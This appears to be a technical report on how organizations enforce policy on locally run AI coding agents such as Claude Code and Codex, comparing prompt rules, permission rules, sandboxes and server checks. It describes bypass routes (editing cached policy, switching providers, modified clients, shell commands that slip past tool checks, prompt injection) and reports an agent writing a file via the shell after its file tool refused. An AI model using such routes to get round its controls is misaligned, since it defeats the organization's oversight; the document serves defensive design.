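# Soft and hard enforcement of policy on AI agents that run on users' own machines

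## What separates soft from hard enforcement

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to do software work. They read and change a project's files, run commands and call outside services. Many, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, run on the user's laptop under the user's account. An organization that allows such agents may still want to limit them with policies, such as a rule that keeps them away from customer records. A policy takes effect at an enforcement point, the software or hardware that checks an action against the policy and can refuse it.

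Enforcement is soft when it works only while the person or program it restricts leaves it in place. It is hard against a particular person or program when they cannot remove it with the privileges they have. The location of the enforcement point matters because people can alter what runs on their own machines. Client-side enforcement runs on the user's machine, often inside the agent's program, while server-side enforcement runs on a machine the user does not control, usually the server that holds the data.

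### How a local agent acts

A local agent consists of a model and a program around it, and only the program has to run on the user's machine. Claude Code, for example, runs in the user's terminal and sends queries to Anthropic's servers, which run the model. Without tools, the model can only return text. The program, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the harness, supplies the tools and manages what the model receives.

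When a user types "fix the failing tests", the program sends the request to the model with standing instructions and notes about the project. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running the test suite. The program checks the call in several steps before running it. According to Anthropic, hooks (scripts that run at a fixed point and can block the action) come first, and rules that deny the call or ask the user about it come later. If the call passes, the program runs it and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next step. One task can take dozens of these rounds.

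The tool call runs with the user's rights. Anthropic says Claude can do whatever the user can do from the command line. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare this with ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor. They looked in deployed agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Only 11 carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. The comparison with ring 0 is fair within the user's account but not for the whole machine, because an ordinary account cannot rewrite the operating system. The agent can reach whatever the user can, which may include the agent's own settings.

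### One test, four parties

Whether a control is soft or hard depends on who can change the mechanism that enforces it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder worked through an early form of this problem, asking whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. Checking his current access is not enough, because he may be able to change the file's access specification, or change who may change it, and so on upward. On a personal laptop this chain is often short, because the rule is in a settings file that the user owns and can change.

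What separates soft from hard enforcement depends on which party the policy must stop. A careless user doesn't mean to break the rule but may approve a prompt without reading it, or ask for something that happens to touch forbidden data. A determined user wants to do what the rule forbids and will spend hours trying. The agent has the user's rights and may propose a way to finish its task that nobody foresaw. An outsider with no account on the machine can steer the agent by planting text in a web page, code repository or document that it reads (prompt injection). The outsider acts only through the agent and can do no more than it can, but chooses its actions with a purpose.

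Whether a control is hard or soft depends on whom it is meant to stop and what it is meant to stop them from doing. For example, a settings file may forbid certain tool calls, while a sandbox (limits that the operating system applies to a process) keeps the agent from writing to that file. The agent cannot change the rule, so an outsider acting through the agent cannot change it either. The user, however, can open the file in an editor and delete the rule. The control is therefore hard against the agent and the outsider but soft against the user. If an administrator takes ownership of the file, as with the managed settings that some agents support, an ordinary user can no longer delete the rule, but she can still run a different agent.

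Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished features that prevent mistakes from protection itself. They wrote that such features may make it likely that any breach is deliberate, but that it would be a mistake to claim they provide security. This seems too harsh for an organization that worries mainly about accidents. The features give it most of what it needs, and if someone does get past the control, the organization can infer that they probably meant to.

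Research on agent permissions mostly considers threats from the agent and from outsiders. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems. Ten treat a well-meaning but fallible agent as the adversary, six treat third-party tools that way, two outside data, and one the agent's provider, with some systems counted more than once. Six define no threat model, and none treats the user as an adversary. That is reasonable for systems meant to let users set their own permissions, but it means that a good result in this literature is little evidence that a system would stop a determined employee. The coding-agent category at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a similar scope. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that an entry had to work through something the contestant controlled, such as a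 web page or a repository. The rules also excluded exploits that needed a permission-less mode, so by that standard a user who switches off the checks has not found a flaw.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the standard account of what a control needs to withstand someone trying to get around it. The United States Air Force, which commissioned the study, wanted people with different clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamperproof, since a check that people can alter gives no assurance. The system must always invoke it, and any program not subject to the check has to be treated as part of the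 security mechanism. The monitor must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, or nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson compared GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting on a user's behalf. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Anderson also wrote that a check inside an application could be good enough for a database query system, provided that the check covers all references to the data and that users can use only the query system and cannot program the machine. A developer's laptop fails the second condition, because developers have to be able to program it.

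Rules in a prompt fare worst. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of the three requirements. No mechanism checks the rule when the agent acts, other text in the same context can override it, and no one can test a large model's behavior completely.

The requirement that the system always invoke the check corresponds to a design principle called complete mediation. In Saltzer and Schroeder's version, the system must check every access to every object for authority, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of reusing an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since.

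Coding agents fall short of this in ordinary use. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through the shell and the programs it starts, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Li and colleagues tested this gap in Gemini CLI. Its file tool refused to write outside the project folder even in a mode that bypasses approvals, but a shell command could write there. When a real model did the task, with no attack involved, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs is a small sample, and the researchers claim only that they saw no exception.

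A monitor at the tool level covers only the actions the agent declares, so some recent designs move the check below the tools. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, and decides on each before it takes effect. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the host's input and output layer, so its coverage does not depend on which interface the agent uses.

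Lower-level checks have less context to work with, because a file write or a network connection carries little information about its purpose. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or refuse must err toward either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. Its design also assumes that the monitor is tamperproof, which may hold against a confined agent but fails against a user with administrator rights. The guarantees in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) are also conditional, and hold if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate to release it. The project includes a code scanner that looks for calls that bypass the gate, but the project says it makes accidental bypass harder "and no more".

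### What a client-side control depends on

Relying on the client, the program on the user's machine, to protect something on a server is a known design error. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-602*, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security". In one of the entry's examples, a server accepts one command that authenticates the user and another that changes an address. The ordinary client sends the second command only after authentication succeeds, but the server does not check that it has. A modified client can therefore skip authentication and change someone else's address.

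The remedy is to repeat every client-side check on the server. MITRE still considers the client's checks useful, because they give honest users early feedback and because input that the client should have rejected may be a sign of attack if it reaches the server. But this remedy requires a server, and for a rule about a file on the laptop itself, there may be nowhere else to run the check. The nearest substitute is an operating system that someone other than the user administers.

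A client-side control depends on four things, and a change in any of them can undo it. One is the policy data: the settings file, the list of allowed tools, and the program's downloaded copy of the organization's rules. Any user or program that can edit this data can change the policy. Li and colleagues found that all three agents they tested could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in its edit mode. They did not show that the programs adopt the changed settings.

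The program that reads the policy matters just as much. Even a correct policy file may have no effect if someone has modified the program or gone back to a version without the check. MITRE warns about this kind of change to the client, and inspecting the policy file alone will not reveal it.

Enforcement also depends on the account the program runs under, the network and the model provider. An administrator account can undo much that an ordinary one cannot. If the program fetches its policy, or a verdict on an action, over the network, someone has to decide what happens when no answer arrives. A control fails open if it lets work continue and fails closed if it stops work. Li and colleagues fed five kinds of failed reply, including an empty answer and a dropped connection, to the model-based reviewers that approve actions in Claude Code and Codex CLI. All ten combinations blocked the action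 after one to three minutes of retries. The provider can refuse service to an account, which gives some leverage to an organization that holds the account. But the program can be run on a different model. For these same tests, the researchers ran all three programs on a single model through a relay.

The last dependency is the user's choice to run that program at all. She can use another agent, write a script or do the work by hand without changing the policy, the program or its surroundings. Substitutes are easy to find. Li and colleagues compared five widely used agents and found that nearly all offered the same functions, including file access and a shell. Removing this dependency requires a control outside the agent's program, such as an administrator's restrictions on what may run on the laptop, or a server that refuses the action regardless of which program requests it.

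### What signatures and keyed codes prove

Organizations often protect policy data with digital signatures or keyed message codes. The author of a message signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A keyed message code instead uses one secret that both sides hold, so either side could have produced it and it cannot settle a dispute between them. If either check succeeds, the recipient knows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. Neither technique shows by itself that the message is recent. A modified program can also verify a signed policy correctly and then ignore it, so something outside the message has to enforce the policy. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, ties each action to a certificate. The certificate is binding because every path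 by which an agent could change the infrastructure rejects credentials other than the broker's.

### One rule in four places

A company keeps its customer database on its own server, and one of its developers uses a coding agent on her laptop. Company policy forbids the agent from reading the database. The company can put this rule in four places, and the results for the four parties depend on which place it chooses.

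| Place of the rule | Careless user | Determined user | Agent itself | Outsider steering the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction text | Often prevents the mistake | Does not stop her | Influences it, does not stop it | Does not stop them |
| Permission rule in the agent's program | Stops the calls it covers | Does not stop her | Stops the calls it covers | Stops the calls it covers |
| Sandbox around the agent's processes | Stops direct access | Does not stop her if she can start the agent without it | Stops direct access | Stops direct access |
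| The database's own access check, with no valid credential in reach | Stops her | Stops her | Stops it | Stops them |

A rule written in the agent's instructions affects only what the model proposes. Anthropic draws this distinction for Claude Code, where instruction text shapes what the model tries and the program enforces the permission rules. The model may well refuse a careless request for last month's biggest customers, which is useful, but if it complies, no enforcement point will block the request. In a long session the program condenses the conversation, and Anthropic says early instructions can get lost. Planted text also reaches the same model as the company's rule, and Li and colleagues hold that the model cannot tell the two apart.

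With a permission rule, the program compares each tool call with the rule and blocks a match, whatever led the model to propose the call. Rashidi argues more generally that an injection achieves nothing if the layer that executes the model's actions blocks them. But a rule blocks only the calls it matches, so a rule against the agent's database tool does not stop a script that opens its own database connection. In scripted runs by Li and colleagues, a shell command reached an internal host under all three programs, although the web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host.

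Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a system that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0 to 98.6 percent of them fragile, depending on the class of bypass. An agent may find such a gap by accident, and an outsider will look for one. The determined developer doesn't need one because she can edit the rule or use another program.

A sandbox lets the company block connections to the database server instead of listing the ways an agent could open one. If the operating system applies the block to the agent's process and every process it starts, the block works whichever tool the agent uses. Course slides from UT Austin describe such limits as holding even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. But the agent can still read an export of the customer table in the project folder, and a helper program that runs outside the sandbox can still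 connect to the database. Isolation software also has bugs. Rashidi lists a patched flaw in runc, a component that many agent sandboxes build on, that allowed a crafted container to escape to the host's file system. The sandbox is also soft enforcement against the developer as long as she can start the agent without it.

The database checks access on the server, and its refusal applies to every program on the laptop. The database administrator can still change the check, so it is soft against the administrator. It is hard against the four parties as long as no credential within their reach opens the database. But if the developer needs customer records for her own work, her account has access to them. The agent runs under that account, so the database may receive the same credential from both. Keeping the credential in a separate process does not protect it, because under every program that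 Li and colleagues tested, a process could read secrets such as API keys from the environment of another process of the same user. The database cannot allow the developer access while refusing the agent until the agent has its own identity and cannot get at hers.

Even then, the developer can fetch the rows herself and save them where the agent will find them. Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after its release "putting strings on information", and found the mechanisms for it rare and incomplete. To enforce a policy against all four parties, the server must therefore bar both this developer and anything running under her account from reading the customer database, which is a broader policy than the one the company wrote down.

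## Claude Code: organization policy applied by a program the user controls

Anthropic lets an organization set one policy for all the copies of Claude Code that its developers run. An administrator writes the policy as a list of settings, and the copy of Claude Code on each laptop, running under the developer's account, reads and applies them. These managed settings can forbid commands, block the agent's access to files, limit which network addresses it can reach and control which hooks run. In the customer-database example, they cover two of the four places for the rule, the permission rule and the sandbox.

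### Which setting wins

When a setting has different values in several places, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranked place. Anthropic ranks managed settings first, followed by the settings a user passes on the command line for one session, her private settings for one project, the settings a project's team shares through its repository, and her general settings for all projects.

Anthropic illustrates the ranking with the one-line tips that appear while the agent works. A developer who turns the tips off in her general settings will still see them in a project whose team has turned them on, unless she also turns them off in her private settings for that project. If her organization turns them on, she can't turn them off in her own files or on the command line.

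Claude Code handles permission rules differently, combining the lists from all levels instead of choosing one. If the company forbids the agent to read a folder of customer exports and the developer's own settings allow it, the agent still cannot read the folder, because Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. A narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The University of Vermont therefore tells its users that a managed deny is absolute.

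The developer can still add allow rules for anything the company did not forbid. A company can prevent this by setting a lock that makes the program ignore permission rules from every source below the managed ones. The ignored rules include deny rules that developers or project teams wrote for their own protection, so Anthropic advises administrators to copy any they rely on into the managed policy.

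The University of Vermont notes that the sandbox's file rules also merge across levels, but that a permission to read overrides a prohibition. A developer's own entry can therefore restore read access to a folder that the company blocked, even though the operating system enforces the final list. To prevent this, Anthropic provides another lock, which limits the list of readable paths to administrators' entries.

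In June 2026 Anthropic described managed settings as ones that "can't be overridden by anything". Its later documentation adds exceptions, most of which only allow a stricter value to apply. For example, if an organization caps how much effort the model may spend on a task, a developer can set a lower cap. Some managed values are also only defaults. A developer can switch from the managed model to another for a session unless the organization also deploys a list of permitted models. An application that embeds Claude Code can also supply its own model, which Anthropic ranks above the managed one.

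A managed value overrides lower-ranked ones because Claude Code contains code that compares the sources and discards the rest. This works only if the program is unmodified and has received the policy. Otherwise, the developer's own settings may be the only ones in effect.

### Who can write to each channel

A policy can reach a laptop in four ways, and they differ mainly in who can change it once it is there.

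| Channel | Where the laptop keeps the policy | Who can change it there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's server | A cached copy in the user's home folder | The user, until the next successful download |
| Device management | The managed preferences on macOS or the machine-wide registry on Windows | An administrator |
| System file | A system folder | An administrator; under Windows Subsystem for Linux, also the user |
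| Windows user registry | The user's own part of the registry | The user |

The server channel is the easiest to set up. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, it suits organizations without device management and users on unmanaged laptops. An owner of the organization's account enters the policy in a web console, and each copy of Claude Code downloads it after the user signs in. Device management takes more work because the organization must first enroll its laptops in mobile device management (MDM), software that installs and protects settings remotely. The user registry requires neither the web console nor MDM, but Anthropic tells administrators to treat it as a "convenience default" because users can write to their own part of the registry.

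When several channels deliver a policy, Claude Code ranks them in the order of the table. By default, it uses the first one that sets anything and ignores most of what the others contain. A company can therefore displace the much longer policy it installed on its laptops by entering one minor option in the web console. Claude Code gives no warning when this happens, although Anthropic says a status command lists the skipped sources. The program still reads certain restrictions from every source an administrator controls, including the lock on the list of permitted network domains. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can also have it combine all of these sources. A channel's rank does not reflect how hard its policy is to change.

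### Why a server's policy is still client-side

The server channel delivers policy from a machine the user does not control, but the program on the user's laptop enforces it. The server only stores and distributes the policy, and the program checks each tool call against its own copy. The program needs nothing from the server to read a file that is already on the laptop, so the server cannot block the read by withholding something.

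An Anthropic setting lets a company restrict the marketplaces, or catalogues, from which its users get plugins (code that extends the agent). Claude Code applies this restriction on the user's laptop, but when a user adds a marketplace from a code repository on claude.ai, the website checks the company's lists itself. A user who altered the program on her laptop could escape the first check but not the second, so only the website's check is hard against her.

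### From startup to the hourly refresh

Before a session begins, Claude Code checks the laptop for policies. If it finds one it cannot parse, for example because an administrator left out a bracket, it does not start, even when another channel has delivered a valid policy. If a policy file is missing, the program runs without it. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar choice for that company's command-line agent, which runs unmanaged if there is no policy file and falls back to a restrictive configuration if the file is invalid. The leniency toward missing files is hard to avoid, since a laptop whose policy was deleted looks the same to the program as one that never had a policy.

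Anthropic says that sessions start without a policy file's rules if the operating system denies Claude Code access to the file and no other administrator policy is present. An administrator who sets the file's permissions too tightly can therefore disable the policy while trying to protect it. Claude Code records the failure in its status output.

Next, Claude Code downloads the policy from Anthropic's server. This step matters most on the first launch, when the laptop has no earlier copy. If the developer signs in while starting the program, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy before opening the session. On any other first launch, or if the five seconds run out, it opens the session and continues the download in the background. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves a brief window without the restrictions. If the download fails, the session continues without the server's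 policy and shows a warning, but any policy installed on the laptop still applies.

On later launches, Claude Code immediately applies most of its cached copy of the policy, then downloads a fresh copy in the background. If the download fails, the program warns the user and keeps using the cached copy. An edit to the cached copy lasts only until the next successful download. To help prevent an edit from interfering with that download, the program does not apply cached values for proxies, certificates, server addresses and credentials until the server has confirmed them, because a false value could redirect the request.

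During a session, the program checks every hour for changes to the organization's policy. Most take effect immediately, but a few wait for the next launch, so a session left open for weeks can fall behind. A failed hourly check does not end the session.

Some changes also need the developer's consent. If the policy contains a hook, a shell command or a proxy address, an interactive session first displays it and asks her to approve it. This protects her from a policy that would run unwanted commands on her laptop, but it gives her little power over the organization, because Claude Code exits if she refuses. The approval step can delay a new rule. Anthropic says that if a session cannot display the question, the program keeps the settings she last approved and asks again in a later session. Runs without an interactive screen, such as automated jobs, apply the new policy for that run only.

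An organization that does not accept these fail-open cases can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`. Claude Code then waits at startup for a fresh copy of the policy and exits if it cannot get one. Once the server has delivered this setting, Claude Code caches it with the rest of the policy and applies it on later launches. The first launch is unprotected, because the setting has not arrived yet, unless the organization also puts it in a policy installed on the laptop.

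The drawback is that developers cannot start Claude Code when the laptop cannot reach Anthropic's server, whether because of an outage or a badly configured firewall. Anthropic exempts the sign-in commands, since an expired login may be the reason the download fails. By November 2026 Anthropic had also begun to describe a stricter startup that it can itself impose on some Team and Enterprise logins. When it does, the developer cannot start a session if the program has neither the settings nor a recent cached copy.

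The option is inconvenient, but its larger limit is that it applies only to sessions that are supposed to download the policy. A session that skips the download starts without waiting for the policy.

### When the policy does not arrive

Claude Code downloads the policy only if it connects directly to Anthropic with a qualifying credential. Organizations can also run it on Claude models hosted by a cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, or route its requests through their own server. According to Anthropic, the program skips the download when the user's environment specifies such a provider or a different server address. Certain machine credentials, including keys that a helper script supplies, also do not trigger the download.

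A credential can also cause Claude Code to apply the wrong policy, even when nobody is trying to evade the right one. Anthropic treats a company's Claude Console account, which developers use to obtain API keys, as a separate organization from its Team or Enterprise account. An automated job that signs in with a Console key receives the Console organization's settings, so the policy the company wrote for its employees doesn't apply to it.

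The server cannot fix a skipped download by sending a corrected setting, because the correction would have to arrive through the same download. The diagnostic command reports the skip and its cause. Organizations that use cloud providers can run a gateway, offered by Anthropic, that supplies the policy in place of Anthropic's server. If the program cannot reach this gateway at startup, it generally exits instead of using its cached copy. Administrators can also deploy a list of permitted providers, and sessions on any other provider fail to start. A list stored only on Anthropic's server depends on the same download, so it makes more sense to install it on the laptop as well.

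Coverage also depends on where the session runs. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud receive the policy from the web console but cannot read a policy file on the developer's laptop. Cowork is a feature of the Claude desktop app that runs on Claude Code. Anthropic says that a Cowork session on the laptop normally reads the policy installed there but never downloads the one from the web console. An organization that uses both cloud sessions and Cowork therefore has to maintain its policy in two places.

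Windows Subsystem for Linux, which lets developers run a Linux system inside Windows, is another exception. By default, Claude Code running there reads only the Linux policy file, which the user can write to, and ignores the protected Windows policy. An administrator can make such sessions inherit the Windows policy. Anthropic's desktop app also turns off these sessions by default on laptops it detects as managed.

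### "Not a security boundary"

In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic called server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and said that a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights. A security boundary is a separation that its maker commits to defending, treating any way across it as a flaw to fix, and Anthropic makes no such commitment for these settings.

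Ordinary user rights are enough to get around the policy because of how it is delivered. The policy is cached in the user's own folder, and she chooses which credential and model provider the program uses. On an unmanaged laptop, no one else controls any of these. The fail-closed option doesn't change that, because it only governs what an unmodified program does when an expected download fails.

The policy is still useful despite Anthropic's statement about the user. A careless developer will not look for the cached policy or change her model provider to avoid a rule she has hardly noticed. In her case, the policy would realistically fail only by accident, such as when an automated job uses the wrong key or a first session opens before the policy arrives. The organization can find most of these failures by checking the status output on a few machines.

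The agent's position also differs, because the program checks its tool calls. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as a protected path, but Anthropic says that it skips the approval prompt for writes there in the mode that bypasses permissions. Li and colleagues used this mode when they found that Claude Code could write to its own settings files. Managed settings can disable the mode. An outsider who steers the agent can then change the settings only if someone or something approves the change, or if it happens inside a command whose effect the program fails to recognize.

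### Matching a command and limiting a connection

How often Claude Code fails to recognize a command depends on what its rules check. A rule for shell commands compares a pattern with the text of the command as the model wrote it, before the command runs. Anthropic cautions that such a rule covers the form of the command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program" that the command starts.

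Anthropic's example is a pattern meant to restrict curl, a standard program for requesting web addresses, to GitHub. The pattern misses commands that put an option before the address, use "https" where the pattern has "http", use a short link that redirects to GitHub, or store the address in a variable first. A developer might write any of these in ordinary work.

If an allow rule misses a command it was meant to match, the user usually gets an unnecessary prompt. A command missed by a deny rule is still checked against the remaining rules and the current permission mode, but these may let it run. Text matching is therefore tolerable for deciding which commands can skip a prompt, but much weaker for forbidding commands.

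Claude Code compensates for some of this. It splits a compound command into its parts, including nested ones, and applies a deny rule if any part matches. It also ignores certain wrappers, such as a command that only adds a time limit. If a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule matches whatever the variable is, but an allow rule matches only if Claude Code recognizes the variable as safe. Claude Code always asks for approval of commands longer than 10,000 characters, because they are too long for it to analyze.

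Better parsing cannot solve the whole problem, because a command's text does not fully determine what it will do. File rules have the same limit. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, these rules cover familiar shell commands that read files, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Course slides from UT Austin describe blocking commands by string pattern as a guardrail against accidents.

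The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* restricts access to files and network domains, so its limits don't depend on how a command is worded. All the variants of the GitHub command eventually connect to GitHub, so a list of permitted domains treats them alike. The short link would work only if the list also permitted the site that redirects it. Anthropic recommends this kind of list for a similar gap, where an administrator has blocked the agent's web-fetching tool but the agent can still request the same page with curl.

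The network limit depends on a few other settings. Developers can add domains to the list unless the administrator locks it. The sandbox also has to be present, and the University of Vermont notes that it does not run on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. Anthropic offers organizations that require sandboxing an option that treats a missing sandbox as a hard failure. If an administrator mistypes the option's value, the program ignores the value so that one error does not stop work on every laptop, but sessions may then run without the required sandbox.

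The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, so a company that wants to protect a folder needs both sandbox rules and permission rules.

### What device management adds

Device management improves on the server channel mainly because the MDM software writes the policy to a location that only an administrator can change. Anthropic recommends this arrangement to organizations that want stronger enforcement. The policy also doesn't depend on a download. It is on the laptop before the first session and applies whichever company hosts the model.

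The fail-closed option and the list of permitted providers are much more useful when an administrator installs them on the laptop, because they then take effect before anything arrives from Anthropic's server. In June 2026 Anthropic also documented a setting that requires the user to sign in to a particular organization. When a managed policy includes this setting, Claude Code rejects accounts from other organizations. It also refuses to start a session that uses an API key, because it cannot verify which organization the key belongs to. The setting does not block sessions on cloud providers, which authenticate their own users.

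Claude Code still performs all these checks, so an altered copy can skip them. The policy can require a minimum version, which stops an outdated copy from starting, but that check is also part of the program. Preventing altered copies from running requires operating system restrictions.

The arrangement is weaker still if the developer is an administrator on her own laptop, because she can then edit the managed policy itself. Anthropic notes that MDM software can restore the original on a schedule, but Claude Code follows the edited version until then. A hook can log edits to settings files but cannot block changes to managed ones. The control is therefore soft against this developer, since device management can at most make her repeat the change.

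A developer can also avoid the policy by using another program. Anthropic states that managed settings do not apply to a developer who calls its API from another tool. It offers a network-level control called Tenant Restrictions, which limits the organizations that users can reach with their credentials. This may keep a developer from using a personal Claude account on the company's network, but it does not require her to use Claude Code with the company's account, and it does not govern agents that run on another company's model.

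## OpenAI Codex: signed policy copies and the operating system sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also reads and applies an organization's policy on the laptop, so it shares many of the weaknesses of Claude Code's managed settings. It differs by signing its local copy of the downloaded policy, so that it can detect edits, and by running the model's commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces this sandbox, which blocks network access and allows writing only in the project folder and temporary folders.

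### Requirements and defaults

An organization can give Codex two kinds of settings, which OpenAI's *Managed configuration* calls requirements and managed defaults. Requirements limit the values users can choose for a setting. Managed defaults set the starting value for each session. Users can change that value while they work, but Codex restores it at the next launch.

Suppose a company turns off network access for the agent's commands as a managed default. The default overrides a developer's own settings file when a session starts, but she can turn the network on once the session is running. To prevent that, the company needs a requirement. The sandbox mode and the approval policy are exceptions. For compatibility with older versions, Codex treats a value for either one in the defaults file as a requirement that permits only that value.

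On Windows, the defaults file is also less protected than the requirements file. It is in the user's home folder, where she can edit it, while the requirements file is in a machine-wide folder. On macOS and Linux, both files are in a system folder.

Requirements can come from OpenAI's servers, device management or the system file, in that order of priority. Codex combines them setting by setting, so a lower-priority source fills in whatever the higher ones leave unset. A minor entry in the web console therefore does not displace a long policy on the laptop, which can happen with Claude Code. However, Codex does not combine policies for user groups. If a developer belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first policy that matches her. If a company limits the sandbox in one group's policy and approvals in the other's, only one of those limits will apply to her.

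Until mid-2026 the cloud channel carried only requirements. *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026) extended it to ordinary configuration, so administrators can no longer assume that every setting from the cloud is binding.

### A request for full access

Suppose a company's requirements permit only workspace-write mode, in which commands can write to the project folder. A developer starts Codex with the option for full access, which would run commands without a sandbox. Codex works out the requested mode from her settings file, any saved profile and the command line, then compares it with the requirements. OpenAI says that when the two conflict, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the user. Workspace-write is the only compatible value here, so the session opens in that mode.

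A company that forbids full access may still have commands running outside the sandbox, because users can approve them. If the agent needs to download a package, for example, Codex asks the developer whether the command may use the network. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

Companies can limit this too. They can require automatic review, in which a second model decides on these requests instead of the user. They can also require the approval policy called "never". Combined with a sandbox, this policy is strict despite its permissive-sounding name, because Codex cannot request an exception.

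OpenAI's internal rules let its engineers' agents run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that view proposed code changes on GitHub or inspect the servers that run OpenAI's software. This avoids many prompts, but the rules match the beginning of a command's text, and a command that only reads can still read something sensitive. The requirements file cannot contain such exemptions because its command rules can only forbid a command or require a prompt. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

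Navigara (2026), a site that tracks software developers' contributions, lists a later change, from August 2026, that lets an organization require automatic review for particular models. When a session with one of these models starts, Codex falls back from full access to workspace-write, and it rejects changes during the session that would undo the protection.

### What the signature on the cached policy detects

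When a developer signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account, Codex can download the organization's requirements from OpenAI. It saves a copy on the laptop and attaches a signature. The signature covers the requirements, the expiry time, and the identity of the user and account. At the next launch, Codex checks the signature before using the copy.

If someone deletes a rule or postpones the expiry time, the signature no longer matches. If someone substitutes a colleague's more lenient policy, the signature is valid but the identity is wrong. In each case, Codex discards the copy and downloads a new one. This is an improvement on Claude Code's cached policy, where an edit can last until the next successful download.

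The expiry time also limits how long an outdated policy can stay in use. In the March 2026 version of the code, a copy expired after 30 minutes, and Codex tried to renew it in the background every five minutes. Codex uses an unexpired copy when it has one, so a session that starts just after a change may still begin with the old policy, although OpenAI tells administrators that new requirements apply as soon as they save them.

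The signature is a message authentication code, which Codex creates and checks with a single key built into the program. OpenAI's server does not sign anything. Because Codex is open source, the key is not secret, and a valid code does not prove that the policy came from OpenAI. OpenAI added this check to prevent unsophisticated tampering, and it does that well. If a developer deletes a line from the file, the deletion has no effect.

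OpenAI could make forgery much harder by having its server sign the requirements with a private key that never reaches the laptop. But checking a signature only determines whether it is valid, and other code in Codex then discards a bad copy or applies a good one. Anyone can compile a version of Codex without that code, and a determined developer could use it to ignore even requirements with a valid signature. OpenAI gives this as its reason for leaving determined circumvention out of the threat model for the cache.

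### When the download fails

As of June 2026, OpenAI described the way Codex applies cloud requirements as "best-effort". If the laptop has no valid copy of the requirements and the download fails or times out, Codex continues without them. The 26 May version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration* had the same wording.

On this description, the control fails open, and the expiry time makes that more likely. Claude Code keeps using its cached policy when a refresh fails, whereas Codex's copy eventually expires. This hardly matters if the laptop is offline, because Codex cannot reach OpenAI's models either. It matters when a fault blocks only the policy download and leaves the model available.

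Codex's code had already changed by then. In January 2026, Codex waited up to five seconds for the requirements to download, then continued without them. By March it allowed 15 seconds and up to five attempts. If these failed for a Business or Enterprise account, Codex failed closed by refusing to load its configuration. OpenAI may have reversed this before June, but it seems more likely that the documentation was out of date. An organization that relies on either behavior should test the version it has installed.

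Failing closed only helps if Codex tries to download the requirements, and it does not try when the developer signs in with an API key or has another kind of ChatGPT plan. On its own machines, OpenAI uses two settings to force users to sign in through ChatGPT and to its own enterprise workspace. Its published example puts these settings in the ordinary configuration file, so a company that copies the example also has to keep users from editing them. OpenAI also installs requirements directly on the laptops, and these do not depend on a download.

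### Choosing a policy by host name

One set of requirements can allow different sandbox modes on different machines. For example, a company might let agents only read files on laptops but also write them on its shared development servers. Codex compares the machine's host name with patterns in the requirements, and the first matching pattern determines which sandbox modes the agent can use.

OpenAI warns administrators not to treat a matching host name as "authenticated device proof", because whoever administers a machine can usually change its name. If a laptop's name fits the pattern for development servers, Codex applies the servers' looser policy to it. This could happen by accident if the pattern is too broad. Stronger evidence of a device's identity has to come from its hardware.

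### How the operating system refuses a command

Programs can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks each request against the rights of the process that made it. A sandbox gives a process fewer rights than the user who started it has. If a sandboxed command tries to write outside the project folder, the kernel blocks the write and returns an error.

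The kernel has no information about why the model tried to write there, so it refuses in the same way whether the attempt was a mistake, followed instructions planted in a web page or had a good reason.

Codex sets up these limits differently on each system, although under Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 it uses the Linux method.

| System | What Codex uses | Effect on a command |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt, the system's own sandbox | The command runs under a profile that matches the chosen mode |
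| Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap restricts which folders the command can see or change, and seccomp filters its requests to the kernel |
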